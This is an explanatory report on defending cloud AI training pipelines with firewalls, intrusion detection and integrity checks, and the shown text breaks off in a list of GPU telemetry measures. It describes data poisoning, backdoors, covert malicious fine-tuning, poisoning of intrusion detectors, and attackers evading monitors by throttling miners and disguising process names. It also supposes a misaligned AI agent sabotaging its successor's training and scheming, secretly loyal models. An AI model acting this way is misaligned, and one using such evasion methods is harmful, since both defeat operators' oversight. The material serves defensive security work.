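# Securing AI training pipelines in the cloud: firewalls, intrusion detection and data-integrity checks

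## What is a training pipeline, and where can it be tampered with?

A training pipeline is the set of data stores, code, networks, machines and saved files used to turn data into a trained machine-learning model. Organisations often run much of it on computers rented from cloud providers, and much of its input, such as web pages, published models and free software libraries, comes from people outside the organisation. Someone who can change one of these inputs, or gain access to the machines, may be able to change how the finished model behaves.

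Information security has three traditional aims: confidentiality (keeping secrets), availability (keeping systems running) and integrity (keeping data and systems free of unauthorised changes). Tampering with a training pipeline is an attack on integrity. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that integrity has had too little attention in AI and may be harder to protect there than in ordinary software. Programmers write explicit instructions, so a reviewer can compare two versions of a program and find the line that changed. But a model learns its behaviour from examples, and the effect of a bad example is spread over a great many numbers, none of which looks wrong on its own. The US National Security Agency and its partners, in *AI Data Security* (2025), likewise start from the premise that whoever can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic of the system that learns from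 it.

### One job from start to finish

Suppose a company that sells accounting software wants an AI coding assistant that follows its in-house conventions. Training a language model from scratch would cost far too much, so the company downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights. Weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how a model turns an input into an output, and training means adjusting them. The developer has already done the *pre-training*, in which a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled text. The company then does the *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task.

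The company first collects training data from its own code, public code and programming discussions on the web, and several thousand worked questions and answers bought from a data vendor. Cleaning scripts then remove duplicates, broken files, stray passwords and anything a quality filter scores too low, and convert the rest to one format. The cleaned data goes into a bucket, a named storage area that the rented machines can reach over the network. The downloaded base model is in another bucket.

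An engineer writes the training code and tests it in a notebook, a web page in which code runs piece by piece. Once the code works, the engineer submits a job. The job request specifies the code, the dataset, the base model, the supporting software, the number of machines, and settings such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step). It also includes a credential, a secret token that identifies the sender. A program called a scheduler then assigns free machines to the job and starts the run.

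This job takes eight machines, each with eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic. Each machine is a *worker*. At every step, each worker takes a different handful of training examples and computes a *gradient*, the direction and size of the weight change that those examples call for. The software averages the eight gradients, and every worker applies the same change. If *w* stands for the weights, *g*₁ to *g*₈ for the gradients and *η* for the learning rate, one step is

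*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*₈) / 8

The update has a minus sign because a gradient, by convention, points towards larger errors. The run repeats this step thousands of times. Every worker applies the average gradient, so a false gradient from one machine changes the weights on all eight.

There is more than one way to average the gradients, and the choice affects whom the company has to trust. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* that with a parameter server, workers send their gradients to one or more central machines, which makes those machines bottlenecks and attractive targets. With AllReduce, the workers combine the gradients among themselves, which removes the dependence on a central server, but the group still has to check who its members are. In large GPU clusters, the traffic often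 runs over RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving its operating system.

Every hour or so the run saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the current weights, so that the company does not lose the whole job if hardware fails. The code also logs the loss, a measure of the model's error, on examples held back from training. At the end, engineers test the last few checkpoints and enter the best one in a model registry, a catalogue of versions approved for use. The programmers' editing tools fetch the coding assistant from the registry.

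In *Becoming the trainer*, a study by IBM's adversary-simulation team, Hawkins lists the key parts of a training environment: the notebook environment, the rented compute, the store for output files and the registry. Notebooks and compute machines often hold credentials for the other parts, so an attacker who breaks into one of them could gain access to the rest.

### Who secures what on rented machines

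The company owns none of the eight machines and shares the work of protecting them with the provider. The *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon Web Services (AWS) makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. On a rented virtual machine, AWS manages the building, the hardware, the host operating system and the virtualisation layer, which divides one physical computer among several customers. The customer manages the guest operating system inside the virtual machine and its security updates, any programs the customer installs, and the settings of the firewall that AWS supplies. For storage services, AWS also manages the operating system and platform, while the customer remains responsible for the data, encryption options and access permissions.

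Providers that specialise in GPUs divide responsibility in much the same way. CoreWeave's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes customers responsible for their software, their data, and the guest operating system and firewall configuration of any virtual server. CoreWeave runs the storage systems, while customers manage the contents of their buckets, including backups and recovery. If someone corrupts the accounting company's dataset there, a clean copy exists only if the company made one. NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model*, which covers clouds run by NVIDIA's partners, makes the operator responsible for everything from the physical site up to the orchestration systems, the software that places jobs on machines. The tenant is responsible for the applications it runs on top.

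A company that buys fine-tuning as a managed service hands more of the pipeline over to the provider. Nscale, another GPU cloud, manages the compute, training software, dataset storage and base model's weights for this service. The customer remains responsible for the content and quality of the training data, the job settings and the access tokens, and the two sides split incident response. Nscale tells customers that it cannot see the substance of their decisions in these areas.

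Under all these arrangements, the customer is responsible for bad examples in a correctly uploaded dataset. The customer is also responsible if an intruder replaces a file using a valid token, because the storage service has correctly carried out a request from an authorised account. In March 2026, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies from seven other countries warned in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* that working with third parties can leave responsibilities unclear and so create security gaps. The agencies advise customers to settle in the contract who is responsible for what, and suggest including a right to audit the provider.

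### What an attacker might want

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish two aims an attacker might have. *Sabotage* makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. *Subversion* gives it hidden behaviour that serves the attacker. A sabotaged coding assistant writes poor code for everyone, whereas a subverted one might write good code nearly all the time but insert a security hole when working on a particular customer's project.

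Attackers usually pursue either goal through *data poisoning*, which means adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes this from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters directly. The distinction matters for defence because a check on the dataset cannot catch an attacker who edits only a checkpoint.

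A *backdoor* is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a certain trigger is present. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that assigns the attacker's chosen label whenever a picture contains a square of white pixels. In a coding assistant, the trigger could be an unusual variable name. Some other forms of subversion need no trigger. A poisoned model may show a steady political bias, which Banerjee and Aarne regard as fairly easy to find because it appears whenever an evaluator asks about the subject. A capable model may also have secret loyalties, meaning that it works towards the attacker's interests across many situations. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the gravest long-term threat because a model that schemes is hard to catch.

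Sabotage should be easier to notice, because it damages the performance that tests measure. But Banerjee, in a shorter essay on the same subject, adds that some attacks could harm a model in real use without lowering its benchmark scores, and that when a score does drop, the cause may be hard to trace. Accidental faults can also lower scores. For instance, NSA points out that duplicate records missed by a cleaning script can make a model memorise its examples and do worse on new ones. If the coding assistant gets worse, an engineer therefore has reason to investigate but not yet to suspect an attack.

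### Attackers by their access

Banerjee and Aarne group attackers by identity: nation states, insiders, terrorist organisations, and AI systems with their own goals. Knowing what an attacker can reach is more useful for choosing a defence. The same intelligence service could post bad code on a public website or recruit an employee, and the controls that might catch each attack are quite different.

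A *contributor of public data* needs no account at the company. They can post code where the collection scripts will find it, edit a page on a crowd-sourced site, or buy a lapsed web domain that a published dataset still links to. The attacker cannot control whether the material survives the filters, enters the training set or has the intended effect, and Banerjee and Aarne describe the tactic as "spray and pray". But it takes few resources to try, and on the network the download is an ordinary, permitted connection.

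A *supplier of models or software* provides something that the company takes in whole, such as the base model, the vendor's questions and answers, or a programming library. The supplier may be dishonest, or someone else may have tampered with its product. NCSC-NZ explains that some model file formats can contain code that runs as soon as a user loads the file. If the base model was trained on poisoned data, the poisoning may also affect the coding assistant, even though the company's own dataset is clean.

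An *intruder with stolen credentials* is an outsider, but the company's systems treat them as an authorised user. Hawkins names file shares, internal wikis, public code repositories and social engineering among the common sources of stolen credentials. The harm an intruder can do depends on the permissions attached to the credentials. An intruder with a read-only token can copy the dataset but needs write access to change it.

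An *insider* has authorized access. Banerjee and Aarne think insiders matter especially after pre-training, when most data comes from private sources that outsiders cannot reach. An insider can also read the filtering code and prepare examples that will pass it. The people who run training jobs handle the data and weights every day, and senior executives may have the authority to override a control. An AI agent that writes or runs training code has the same kind of access. Banerjee and Aarne therefore think a misaligned agent, one with goals that its developers did not intend, could sabotage its successor's training.

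### The controls, and where each applies

A *firewall* allows or blocks network connections by rule. The accounting company's firewall might let its workers connect only to one another and to the storage buckets. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007) defines an *intrusion detection system* (IDS) as software that automates the monitoring of a computer system or network for signs of possible incidents. An *intrusion prevention system* (IPS) does the same and can also try to stop what it flags. Network-based systems examine traffic, most often at the boundary between two networks, while host-based systems examine a single machine, including its logs, running programs and file changes.

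These systems find suspicious activity by signature detection, which matches events against patterns of known attacks, or by anomaly detection, which flags departures from a learned or stated norm. Many of the incidents they detect are innocent. Radack gives the example of a user who mistypes an address and tries to connect to the wrong system. A detector's *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, is therefore important. Radack was summarising NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), which NIST has never replaced. NIST published a draft revision in 2012 but later retired it because the comments it had received no longer fitted current technologies or threats. The guide's definitions are still useful, but they predate large GPU clusters.

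Integrity checks work on files and records rather than on traffic. A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. A *digital signature* is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a certain key approved a file's exact contents; it is unrelated to the attack signatures in an IDS. A *provenance record* is a log of where data, code or a model came from and what has happened to it since. Machines also provide evidence through *telemetry* (measurements such as power draw, memory use and traffic) and *attestation* (a hardware-signed statement of which software and settings a machine started with).

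For the accounting company's job, the main points of exposure and the controls that bear on them are as follows.

| Pipeline stage | What an attacker could alter | Controls that could flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Public code and web pages; the vendor's questions and answers | Provenance records; hashes from the original publisher; statistical screening of the content |
| Cleaning | Filter rules, labels, or the choice of records to keep | Signed revisions of data and scripts; comparison of the data before and after |
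| Storage | Files in the bucket, after cleaning has finished | A fresh hash check before training; storage access logs; anomaly detection on account activity |
| Base model and software | Weights with a backdoor; libraries or model files with malicious code | Supplier signatures; file scanners; behavioural tests in isolation |
| Job submission | The dataset, code, software or settings that the request names | Access rules and approvals; anomaly detection on job requests; a firewall, if the job opens a forbidden connection |
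| Distributed training | Gradients from a worker; code or settings during the run | Comparison of workers' gradients; telemetry; attestation of each machine's starting state |
| Checkpoints | Saved weights, between one save and the next load | Hashes and signatures; comparison with the logged loss |
| Model registry | The approved file, or the entry that points to it | A signature check on loading; registry logs; repeat tests of the model |

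## What can firewalls and intrusion detection see in a training cluster?

The accounting company's eight machines exchange several kinds of traffic, and operators of GPU clusters commonly give each kind its own network. The *management network* carries logins, job submissions, the scheduler's commands and telemetry. The *storage network* carries the dataset and base model to the workers and checkpoints back to the bucket. The *GPU network*, also called the fabric, carries gradients and is usually the fastest. Some machines also have outside connections, which the company uses to download public code, software libraries and the open-weight model.

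*Segmentation*, which means splitting a network into parts and controlling the traffic between them, limits what an intruder can reach. Someone who takes over a notebook still has to get through a firewall to reach the workers. The boundaries between parts are also convenient places for an IDS, because traffic from one part to another has to cross them.

### What a firewall can enforce on each network

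A *default-deny* firewall blocks every connection that no rule explicitly allows, so an administrator has to list the connections a job needs. On the management network, the rules might let engineers reach the scheduler only from the company's private network. Without such a rule, anyone on the internet can try to submit a job. Attackers have used this method to hijack clusters running Ray, a program that distributes Python work across machines.

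On the storage network, firewall rules might let workers reach only the storage service. A firewall cannot easily distinguish reads from writes, since both go to the same address over the same encrypted connection. To keep a worker from overwriting the dataset, the company has to restrict the permissions on the worker's token.

*Outbound filtering* applies the same approach to connections leaving the cluster. A worker rarely needs the internet during a run. If a malicious library tries to send a checkpoint to an unknown server, the firewall can refuse the connection and log the attempt, and the log entry may be the first sign of a break-in. The filter is less useful on the machine that collects public code, which has to contact thousands of websites that nobody can vet in advance. The company can at least block that machine's direct access to the workers, so that files reach them only through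 the bucket.

An intruder may also send data to a destination that the firewall rules allow. For example, if the rules permit any connection to the cloud provider's storage service, the intruder can copy the weights to their own bucket at that provider.

A conventional firewall works poorly on the GPU network. A central firewall would have to handle every gradient at full speed, and one running on the worker would miss most of the traffic because RDMA bypasses it.

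### Signature and anomaly detection, step by step

A signature-based network IDS works on a copy of the traffic at a crossing. It reassembles packets into connections, identifies the protocol, and compares addresses and contents with a list of rules. A rule might contain the address of a known cryptocurrency-mining service or a sequence of bytes from a known exploit. On a match, the IDS raises an alarm that identifies the rule, so an analyst can tell at once what set it off. An IPS can also drop the connection. But a new attack may match no rule, and when traffic is encrypted, the IDS can compare little except addresses, sizes and timing.

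Anomaly detection starts with a record of activity that the operator believes to be normal. Software turns the record into *features*, numbers such as bytes sent per minute or destinations contacted, and fits a model of how they usually vary. It computes the same features for new activity, scores how far they depart from the norm, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Suppose the coding-assistant job has written one checkpoint an hour to the same bucket for weeks. If a worker then sends a checkpoint-sized stream of data to a new address, both the volume and the destination will raise the score, even if the attacker's tools are new.

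Training traffic is repetitive, so anomalies should be easier to find in it than in office traffic. But engineers keep changing what they train, and a larger model or a new dataset also shifts the traffic features. If the detection threshold is low, each such change sets off an alarm.

Both methods also work inside a machine, where sensors can observe activity that encryption hides on the network. A particularly useful source is the *system call*, a program's request for the operating system to open a file, start another program or make a network connection. A signature rule might flag a training process that starts a command shell, while an anomaly detector learns the usual frequency and order of calls. On Linux, many sensors collect calls through eBPF, which runs small, pre-checked programs inside the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. Cloud jobs often run in *containers*, software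 packages that run separately but share the machine's kernel, so one sensor can cover every container on the machine.

### FedMon, a detector for several clusters

Zehra, Syed and Faseeha (2025), in *FedMon*, describe an anomaly detector that learns from several clusters without pooling their logs. In each cluster, an eBPF sensor collects system calls and network events. Software on the spot condenses them into counts, timing statistics and short sequences of calls. Two models then score each stretch of activity:

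- A *variational autoencoder* compresses the features and tries to reconstruct them, which it does badly for patterns unlike those it was trained on. All the clusters train this model together by sending weight updates to a central server, while the raw records stay where they are.
- An *isolation forest* splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate one point from the rest. Outliers separate quickly. Each cluster has its own forest, fitted to its local habits.

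Depending on the combined score, FedMon logs the activity, slows it down or blocks the system calls. Of four widely used eBPF tools that Zehra and colleagues list, KubeArmor and Tetragon can also block activity, but Falco and Tracee only record it.

FedMon caught 91% of attacks (recall), and 94% of its alarms were correct (precision). It used over 60% less bandwidth between clusters than a system that streamed all the features to one place.

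In their small test, Zehra and colleagues emulated three clusters on a single computer, with a web server and a database as the normal workload. The attacks were cryptocurrency mining, data theft and reverse shells (connections that give an outsider a command line). All three would be worth catching in the accounting company's cluster, but the results may not apply there. Mining stands out on a web server because it computes heavily, whereas a training machine computes heavily all day anyway. Precision also depends on how common attacks are, so it would fall in a cluster that was rarely attacked.

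### Why RDMA traffic escapes most sensors

Ordinarily, a program sends data by handing it to the kernel, which divides it into packets, applies the host firewall's rules and passes the packets to the network card. The receiving machine's kernel does the same in reverse. Host firewalls and packet-capture tools attach to this path.

RDMA, by contrast, moves data without passing it through either machine's kernel. As Kim, Park and Kim (2025) explain in *Noisy Neighbor*, a program first creates a *queue pair*, its end of a connection, and registers a region of memory with the network card. The cards then move the data themselves. GPU clusters can also use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets the card access GPU memory directly and skip the usual copy in the host's main memory (*The Life of a Token*, 2026). A system-call sensor may therefore record a worker setting up its connections at the start of a job,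 but none of the gradients sent over them for hours afterwards.

The storage network may have the same blind spot. *RoCE BALBOA* (Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2026) puts RDMA's share of cloud network traffic at up to 70%, and *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) describes a storage system built around RDMA. Each registered region of memory has a *memory key*, and anyone with the key and the memory address can read or write there without a further login. If a key leaks, an intruder can copy data at high speed without triggering any software check.

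Hintze (2021), in *InfiniBand Network Monitoring*, a master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, tried to recover some visibility. An earlier thesis at the institute had found that standard tools could not capture packets sent with the native commands of InfiniBand, a type of network designed for RDMA. Hintze instead used RoCE, which runs RDMA over Ethernet, and connected two workstations with a 100-gigabit cable. Each workstation had an NVIDIA BlueField, a *SmartNIC* (a network card with its own processor and operating system). Hintze sent ordinary internet-protocol traffic at fixed speeds for two minutes at a time, ran each test five times, and counted the packets each monitoring tool lost.

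| Tool and where it captured traffic | 1 Gbps | 3 Gbps | 5 Gbps | 10 Gbps | 25 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireshark, on the host | 3.1% | 33.3% | 54.9% | 76.5% | 90.0% |
| tcpdump, on the host | 7.4% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 53.0% | 70.8% |
| tshark (Wireshark without a graphical interface), on the card | 65.7% | 88.2% | 98.2% | – | – |
| tcpdump, on the card | 98.6% | 98.9% | 98.2% | – | – |
| ntopng, using flow records from the card | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.6% |

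The ordinary capture tools could not keep up. On the card, they worked only after Hintze turned off *hardware offload*, which lets the card forward packets without passing them through its processor. With offload on, a capture on the card contained the first ordinary packet and then only RDMA operations. ntopng did far better with offload on because it used *flow records*, which summarize each connection, including who communicated with whom, when, and how much data they exchanged.

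Hintze's experiment measured losses on ordinary internet-protocol traffic at up to 25 gigabits per second. It did not test gradients moving between GPUs by RDMA, and AI training links now reach hundreds of gigabits per second. The results therefore support a narrower claim than Hintze's conclusion that flow records are a workable way to monitor InfiniBand traffic. Flow records could show that a worker has begun to communicate with a machine outside its job, but they omit the contents of the traffic, so a false gradient would look the same as a genuine one.

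*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) found RDMA's own protections insufficient against attackers on the network or on the connected machines, which makes poor visibility a more serious problem. Presenting the work at an industry workshop, Taranov (2021) counted ten vulnerabilities and six attacks that the team had carried out. The attacks included sending packets under another machine's identity, gaining unauthorised access to memory and disrupting service. Rothenberger and colleagues stress that these weaknesses threaten integrity as well as secrecy. In a training cluster, someone who can write to a worker's memory might change a gradient without touching the dataset or the job request. The team also proposed eight countermeasures for existing networks, so the findings may not apply to a cluster that an operator has since hardened.

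### Keys and monitors in the network hardware

Hardware makers reply that the network itself can enforce access rules. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* argues that even an intruder with full administrator rights on a server cannot override keys that the adapters and switches enforce.

NVIDIA explains in its guide for administrators that each data packet carries a 16-bit *partition key* identifying a group of machines. The receiving adapter, or the switch next to it, compares the key with a list controlled by the network's central manager and discards the packet if nothing matches. This is the GPU network's closest equivalent to a firewall. If a provider puts the accounting company's workers in one partition and another customer's in a second, neither group can reach the other. The adapter also ties each memory key to particular queue pairs,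 so a stolen key does not work on the wrong connection. Devices report protocol violations to the manager in alerts called *traps*, which give the network a basic form of intrusion detection.

The guide also states that these keys are access tokens, not cryptographic keys, so they neither conceal the traffic nor prove that its contents are unaltered. NVIDIA's shorter article describes faking a device's hardware identity as nearly impossible, but the guide warns that an untrusted adapter could do it and recommends giving the manager a fixed list of which device belongs on which port. Even with that list, an intruder who controls one of the job's own workers has little need to fake anything, because the worker already has valid keys and its packets will pass the checks.

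Tests and newly disclosed flaws from 2025 and 2026 also cast doubt on how well the cards separate customers who share them. Kim and colleagues ran containers on a shared BlueField-3, each with its own *virtual function*, a share of the card that software can use like a separate card. When one container overloaded the card with RDMA requests, another's bandwidth fell from 26.61 to 1.64 gigabits per second. The attacking container followed the protocol throughout, so a system that looks for protocol violations would not detect it. Kim and colleagues propose measuring each container's use of the card and slowing down the abusive ones, but they have not yet fully built the system. The attack alters no data, but it could sabotage a training run by making it much slower.

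Other flaws could give an attacker control of the card. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes one in NVIDIA's ConnectX and BlueField cards, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. A user with access to a virtual function might be able to run their own code on the card. In July 2026, Cyber Security News reported another BlueField flaw, which a low-privileged user of a virtual machine could exploit. An intruder who controls the card may be able to switch off the protections that run on it or tamper with its firmware (built-in software).

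It is still useful to run a monitor on the card, because an intruder on the host has a harder time disabling it and it can inspect traffic that never reaches the host's kernel. Heer and colleagues built a research card with reprogrammable chips and added a small neural network that searches packets for executable programs. It inspected a 100-gigabit link without slowing it down. The detector caught 97.83% of executables that filled a whole payload and 89.35% of those partly embedded in other data. They trained it to distinguish malware from ordinary tables, images and text, so it isn't designed to flag poisoned training data, which is usually ordinary text.

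Other designs are at an earlier stage or have less public evidence behind them. *FSNIC* (2026) presents a flow-based IDS for network cards, but its designers have yet to test it on a physical card with live traffic. NVIDIA already offers a monitor called Argus, which runs on a BlueField card and examines selected parts of the host's memory without accessing user data, according to the *DOCA Argus Service Guide*. NVIDIA advertises detection up to 1,000 times faster than existing tools that install no software on the host. For the newer BlueField-4, it claims that the security software can enforce network and file-access rules at up to 800 gigabits per second. Both figures describe speed, and an operator would also need to know what share of attacks Argus catches and how often it raises false alarms. If Argus reads no user data, it presumably cannot assess training examples.

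### The cost of blocking

Wrongly blocking a machine can do more harm in a training cluster than in an office, where it usually inconveniences one person. In *synchronous* training, no worker can finish a step until the gradients from all of them have arrived. If an IPS cuts off one of the accounting company's eight machines, the other seven wait and all 64 GPUs stop doing useful work. Unless the software can continue with fewer workers, the run eventually fails and has to restart from the last checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints, an interruption at a random moment loses half an hour of work on average, or 32 GPU-hours. A run on 1,000 such machines would lose 4,000 GPU-hours, plus the restart time.

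Slowing down a suspicious process, as FedMon can, may disrupt training almost as much, because the whole job then runs at the slowed worker's pace. An attacker who learns what triggers the IPS could set it off to sabotage the run.

Automatic blocking makes most sense for connections that training does not depend on, such as a worker's unexpected attempt to reach the internet. For odd behaviour between workers, it may be better to alert a person who can decide whether to stop the job. That avoids some needless restarts but gives a real attacker more time.

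### Poisoning the detector

A detector that learns from data is itself vulnerable to data poisoning. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, tested this on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset that describes network flows by more than 80 features. They altered a tiny part of the training data to create a backdoor, then trained a neural network on the data to tell harmless flows from several kinds of attack. The backdoor was meant to let malicious traffic pass as harmless when it contained a trigger, which was a pattern in one or two features, such as the time between packets.

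Spelter and colleagues report that altering 0.001% of the training data, or one flow in 100,000, is enough for an effective backdoor, but their detailed results are more mixed. In one set of tests on brute-force attacks, in which an intruder tries many passwords, the backdoor worked 28% of the time at that level, 79% at 0.002% and every time at 0.005%. A trigger that combined two measures of packet rate worked almost every time, even at the lowest levels they tested. In a test with a different pair of features, accuracy on clean data stayed at about 97%, so a routine evaluation would not have revealed the backdoor.

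Spelter and colleagues looked for such a trigger by training a second model on a small, trusted dataset and ranking the features by how differently the two models responded to changes in them. The poisoned feature ranked first in two of the three cases they report. In the third, it scored 0.889 and an untouched feature scored 0.914. They also removed the neurons most involved in the backdoor and briefly retrained the model on clean data. This cut the backdoor's success rate to 3% or less at most poisoning levels, but the rate was still 26% at the 0.005% level.

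The study covers one dataset, one type of neural network and four common kinds of attack, and it did not use traffic from a GPU cluster. An attacker would also need a way to get altered flows into the detector's training data. If the operator retrains the detector on recent traffic, an intruder already inside the network might be able to add such flows by generating traffic, but they may not control how the operator labels it. Signature rules avoid this problem because they do not learn from traffic.

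Sharing a detector between clusters adds a risk, because an attacker who controls one cluster can send the detector poisoned updates. When Zehra and colleagues simulated this attack on FedMon, detection got worse if the server averaged the updates as usual, but held up if the server used a rule that rejects inconsistent updates.

### Poisoned data on an authorised connection

Suppose the accounting company had a monitor that recorded every packet and system call and recognised every intrusion. If a dishonest employee at the data vendor added 50 examples that teach the coding assistant to insert a security hole, the upload would still look like any other. The questions and answers would arrive from the vendor's usual address, through the vendor's own account, in the expected format. The file would contain no malicious program, and the cleaning scripts would read it with the same system calls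 as before.

Reading the examples in full would not settle the matter either, because someone would still have to judge what they would teach the model. That depends on their content, the rest of the dataset and the training method, and hardly at all on how the file arrived. The same is true of poisoned code that the company downloads from a public website. An intruder who uses a stolen token to replace the dataset is somewhat more likely to be noticed, because the time of the change or the machine it came from may be unusual. If an engineer later finds bad examples in the dataset, the connection logs can help establish which account delivered them and which training jobs have read the file since.

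## Can monitoring pick out an unusual training request?

A *training request* is any instruction that starts a training run or changes what a run will do. It can be a job submitted to a scheduler, a call to a provider's fine-tuning service, or a change to an existing job's code or data source. A firewall that lets the sender connect to the scheduler also lets through any training request the sender makes. A monitor can also examine the account behind the request, the data and software the request names, and how the machines behave once the job is running.

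### What a request reveals

Much of the evidence is in the *audit log*, a record of who did what on a system and when. On AWS, for example, the logging service CloudTrail records each call that starts a managed training job. The entry includes the account, the internet address the call came from, the time, the location of the dataset, the number and type of machines, and the *image*, the package of software the job will run. The accounting company could compare each new entry with its engineers' usual requests, but almost any difference can have an innocent cause.

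| What to check | What would be unusual | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | An account that has never trained a model | A new engineer |
| Place and time | An unfamiliar network at three in the morning | An engineer who is travelling |
| Dataset and base model | A storage bucket outside the company | A trial of a new data vendor |
| Code and image | Software that nobody at the company has reviewed | A quick experiment |
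| Size and settings | 64 machines, when similar jobs used eight | A larger model |
| Behaviour of the machines | Very low power draw during a supposed training run | Slow storage that leaves the GPUs waiting for data |

Some of these checks need no statistics. The company could use an *allow-list*, which permits only listed values, to restrict jobs to reviewed images and its own buckets. It could also require a second person's approval for jobs on more than eight machines. Anomaly detection is better suited to details that vary too much to list, such as working hours or the usual length of a job.

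The log may also have gaps. By default, CloudTrail does not record reads and writes of individual files in a bucket. Unless the company turned on that recording, its log would show which job read the dataset but not which account had replaced a file the night before. An intruder with administrator rights may also switch logging off or delete entries, so copies of the log are safer in a separate account where the training cluster's administrators cannot erase them.

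A changed data source is particularly easy to miss. If a nightly job requests the "latest" version of a dataset, every request looks the same, even after someone has altered the data. If the job instead identified the dataset by its cryptographic hash, the request would have to change whenever the file did.

### Ray clusters that accepted jobs from anyone

The attackers who hijacked Ray clusters began by submitting jobs through an interface that originally had no login. Any program that could reach the interface over the network could submit code, and Ray would run it. Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, considered this a design choice because it expected customers to run Ray only inside a protected network. In 2023, security researchers had the missing login listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale disputed the entry, and some vulnerability scanners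 left it out of their reports.

In March 2024, the security firm Oligo reported that attackers had been taking over Ray clusters since at least September 2023, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on the machines and collected credentials for databases and other services. With that access, they could also have altered datasets or models. In November 2025, Oligo described a second campaign, in which attackers used hijacked clusters to search for others to take over. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers that anyone on the internet could reach.

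A monitor would have had plenty of evidence. The jobs came from unfamiliar addresses, ran code that wasn't part of any of the owner's projects, and connected to mining services. Processors were also busy when nobody had scheduled any work. But according to Oligo, the attackers in the second campaign limited their mining programs to about 60% of the processor's capacity and named them after ordinary system programs. An alarm triggered only by full load or strange names would have missed them.

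Authentication would have helped more than a better detector. This kind of alarm goes off after Ray has started the attacker's code, which may need only seconds to copy a credential. Requiring a login would have blocked the job before any of its code ran, without anyone having to tune a threshold or respond to an alert. Ray's developers added optional token authentication in version 2.52.0, released in November 2025.

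The same version fixed another flaw, which left Ray open to attack even when it was kept off the public internet, as is usually advised. MITRE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) explains that an attacker could reach Ray through the web browser of a developer who was running it, if the developer visited a malicious website or loaded a malicious advertisement. Ray was meant to reject requests from browsers, but it identified them by a label that the sender could change. The request came from the developer's own computer, so a check on where it came from would have found nothing unusual.

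When MITRE published the record, an assessment by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed only a proof of concept, a demonstration that the attack could work. On 17 August 2026, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. It gave federal agencies until 20 August to install the fix or stop using the software. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* describes this as one of the shortest deadlines CISA sets. By then the fix had been available for almost nine months.

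### Requests from someone with valid access

Requiring a login does little to stop an insider who has legitimate access. In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with a research team's model-training jobs. It denied online rumours that the sabotage had affected 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars, and said that its commercial projects were unaffected. The following month Reuters, citing the state-owned *Legal Weekly*, reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging that they had tampered with code.

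The intern would have passed nearly every check on the sender, as a team member with a real account and a reason to edit code and submit jobs. The baseline for a detector trained on the team's usual activity would have included the intern's activity too. ByteDance did not publicly explain how it found the interference, so it is unclear from this case whether any particular monitor worked or failed.

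The changes themselves are likely to be better evidence in a case like this. If several colleagues' runs start failing, an engineer can look up who edited the shared code or files shortly before each failure. Requiring a second person to approve changes to shared training code would give that person a chance to notice the edit before it does any damage. Separate permissions for each job also help, because an employee who can run an experiment may not need to modify someone else's.

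### Screening customers' fine-tuning data

Companies that sell fine-tuning routinely receive datasets from strangers with valid accounts, so they examine what the requests contain. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it said it would screen customers' training data with its moderation service and a second system based on GPT-4. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Azure cloud service scans the dataset before training for categories such as violence and hate, and can refuse the job. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful.

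Halawi and colleagues showed in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024) that a dataset can teach harmful behaviour even if every example in it looks harmless.

These screens protect the public from the provider's customers, but they do much less to protect a customer from a dishonest supplier. A scan for violence or hate is unlikely to flag a vendor's examples of insecure code. Catching those would require a filter designed for poisoned data.

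A thief with one of the company's access tokens could also order a fine-tuning job that the provider accepts as genuine. The company can spot such a job more easily than the provider can, because it knows which jobs it planned. If it orders only two or three a month, the provider could notify a second employee at the company about each one, and that person would need about a minute to confirm it.

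### Telling training from other work by its telemetry

Once a job starts, the machines running it produce evidence beyond what the sender wrote in the request. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether simple measurements are enough to recognise training. They were interested in regulation, because several proposed rules and treaties would require authorities to know who is training large models. The owner of a cluster meant only for *inference* (running finished models) could use the same method to look for unauthorised training.

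They used nine measurements that NVIDIA GPUs report anyway, and read them once a second:

- how busy the processor and the memory are (two measurements), and how much memory is in use;
- power draw and temperature;
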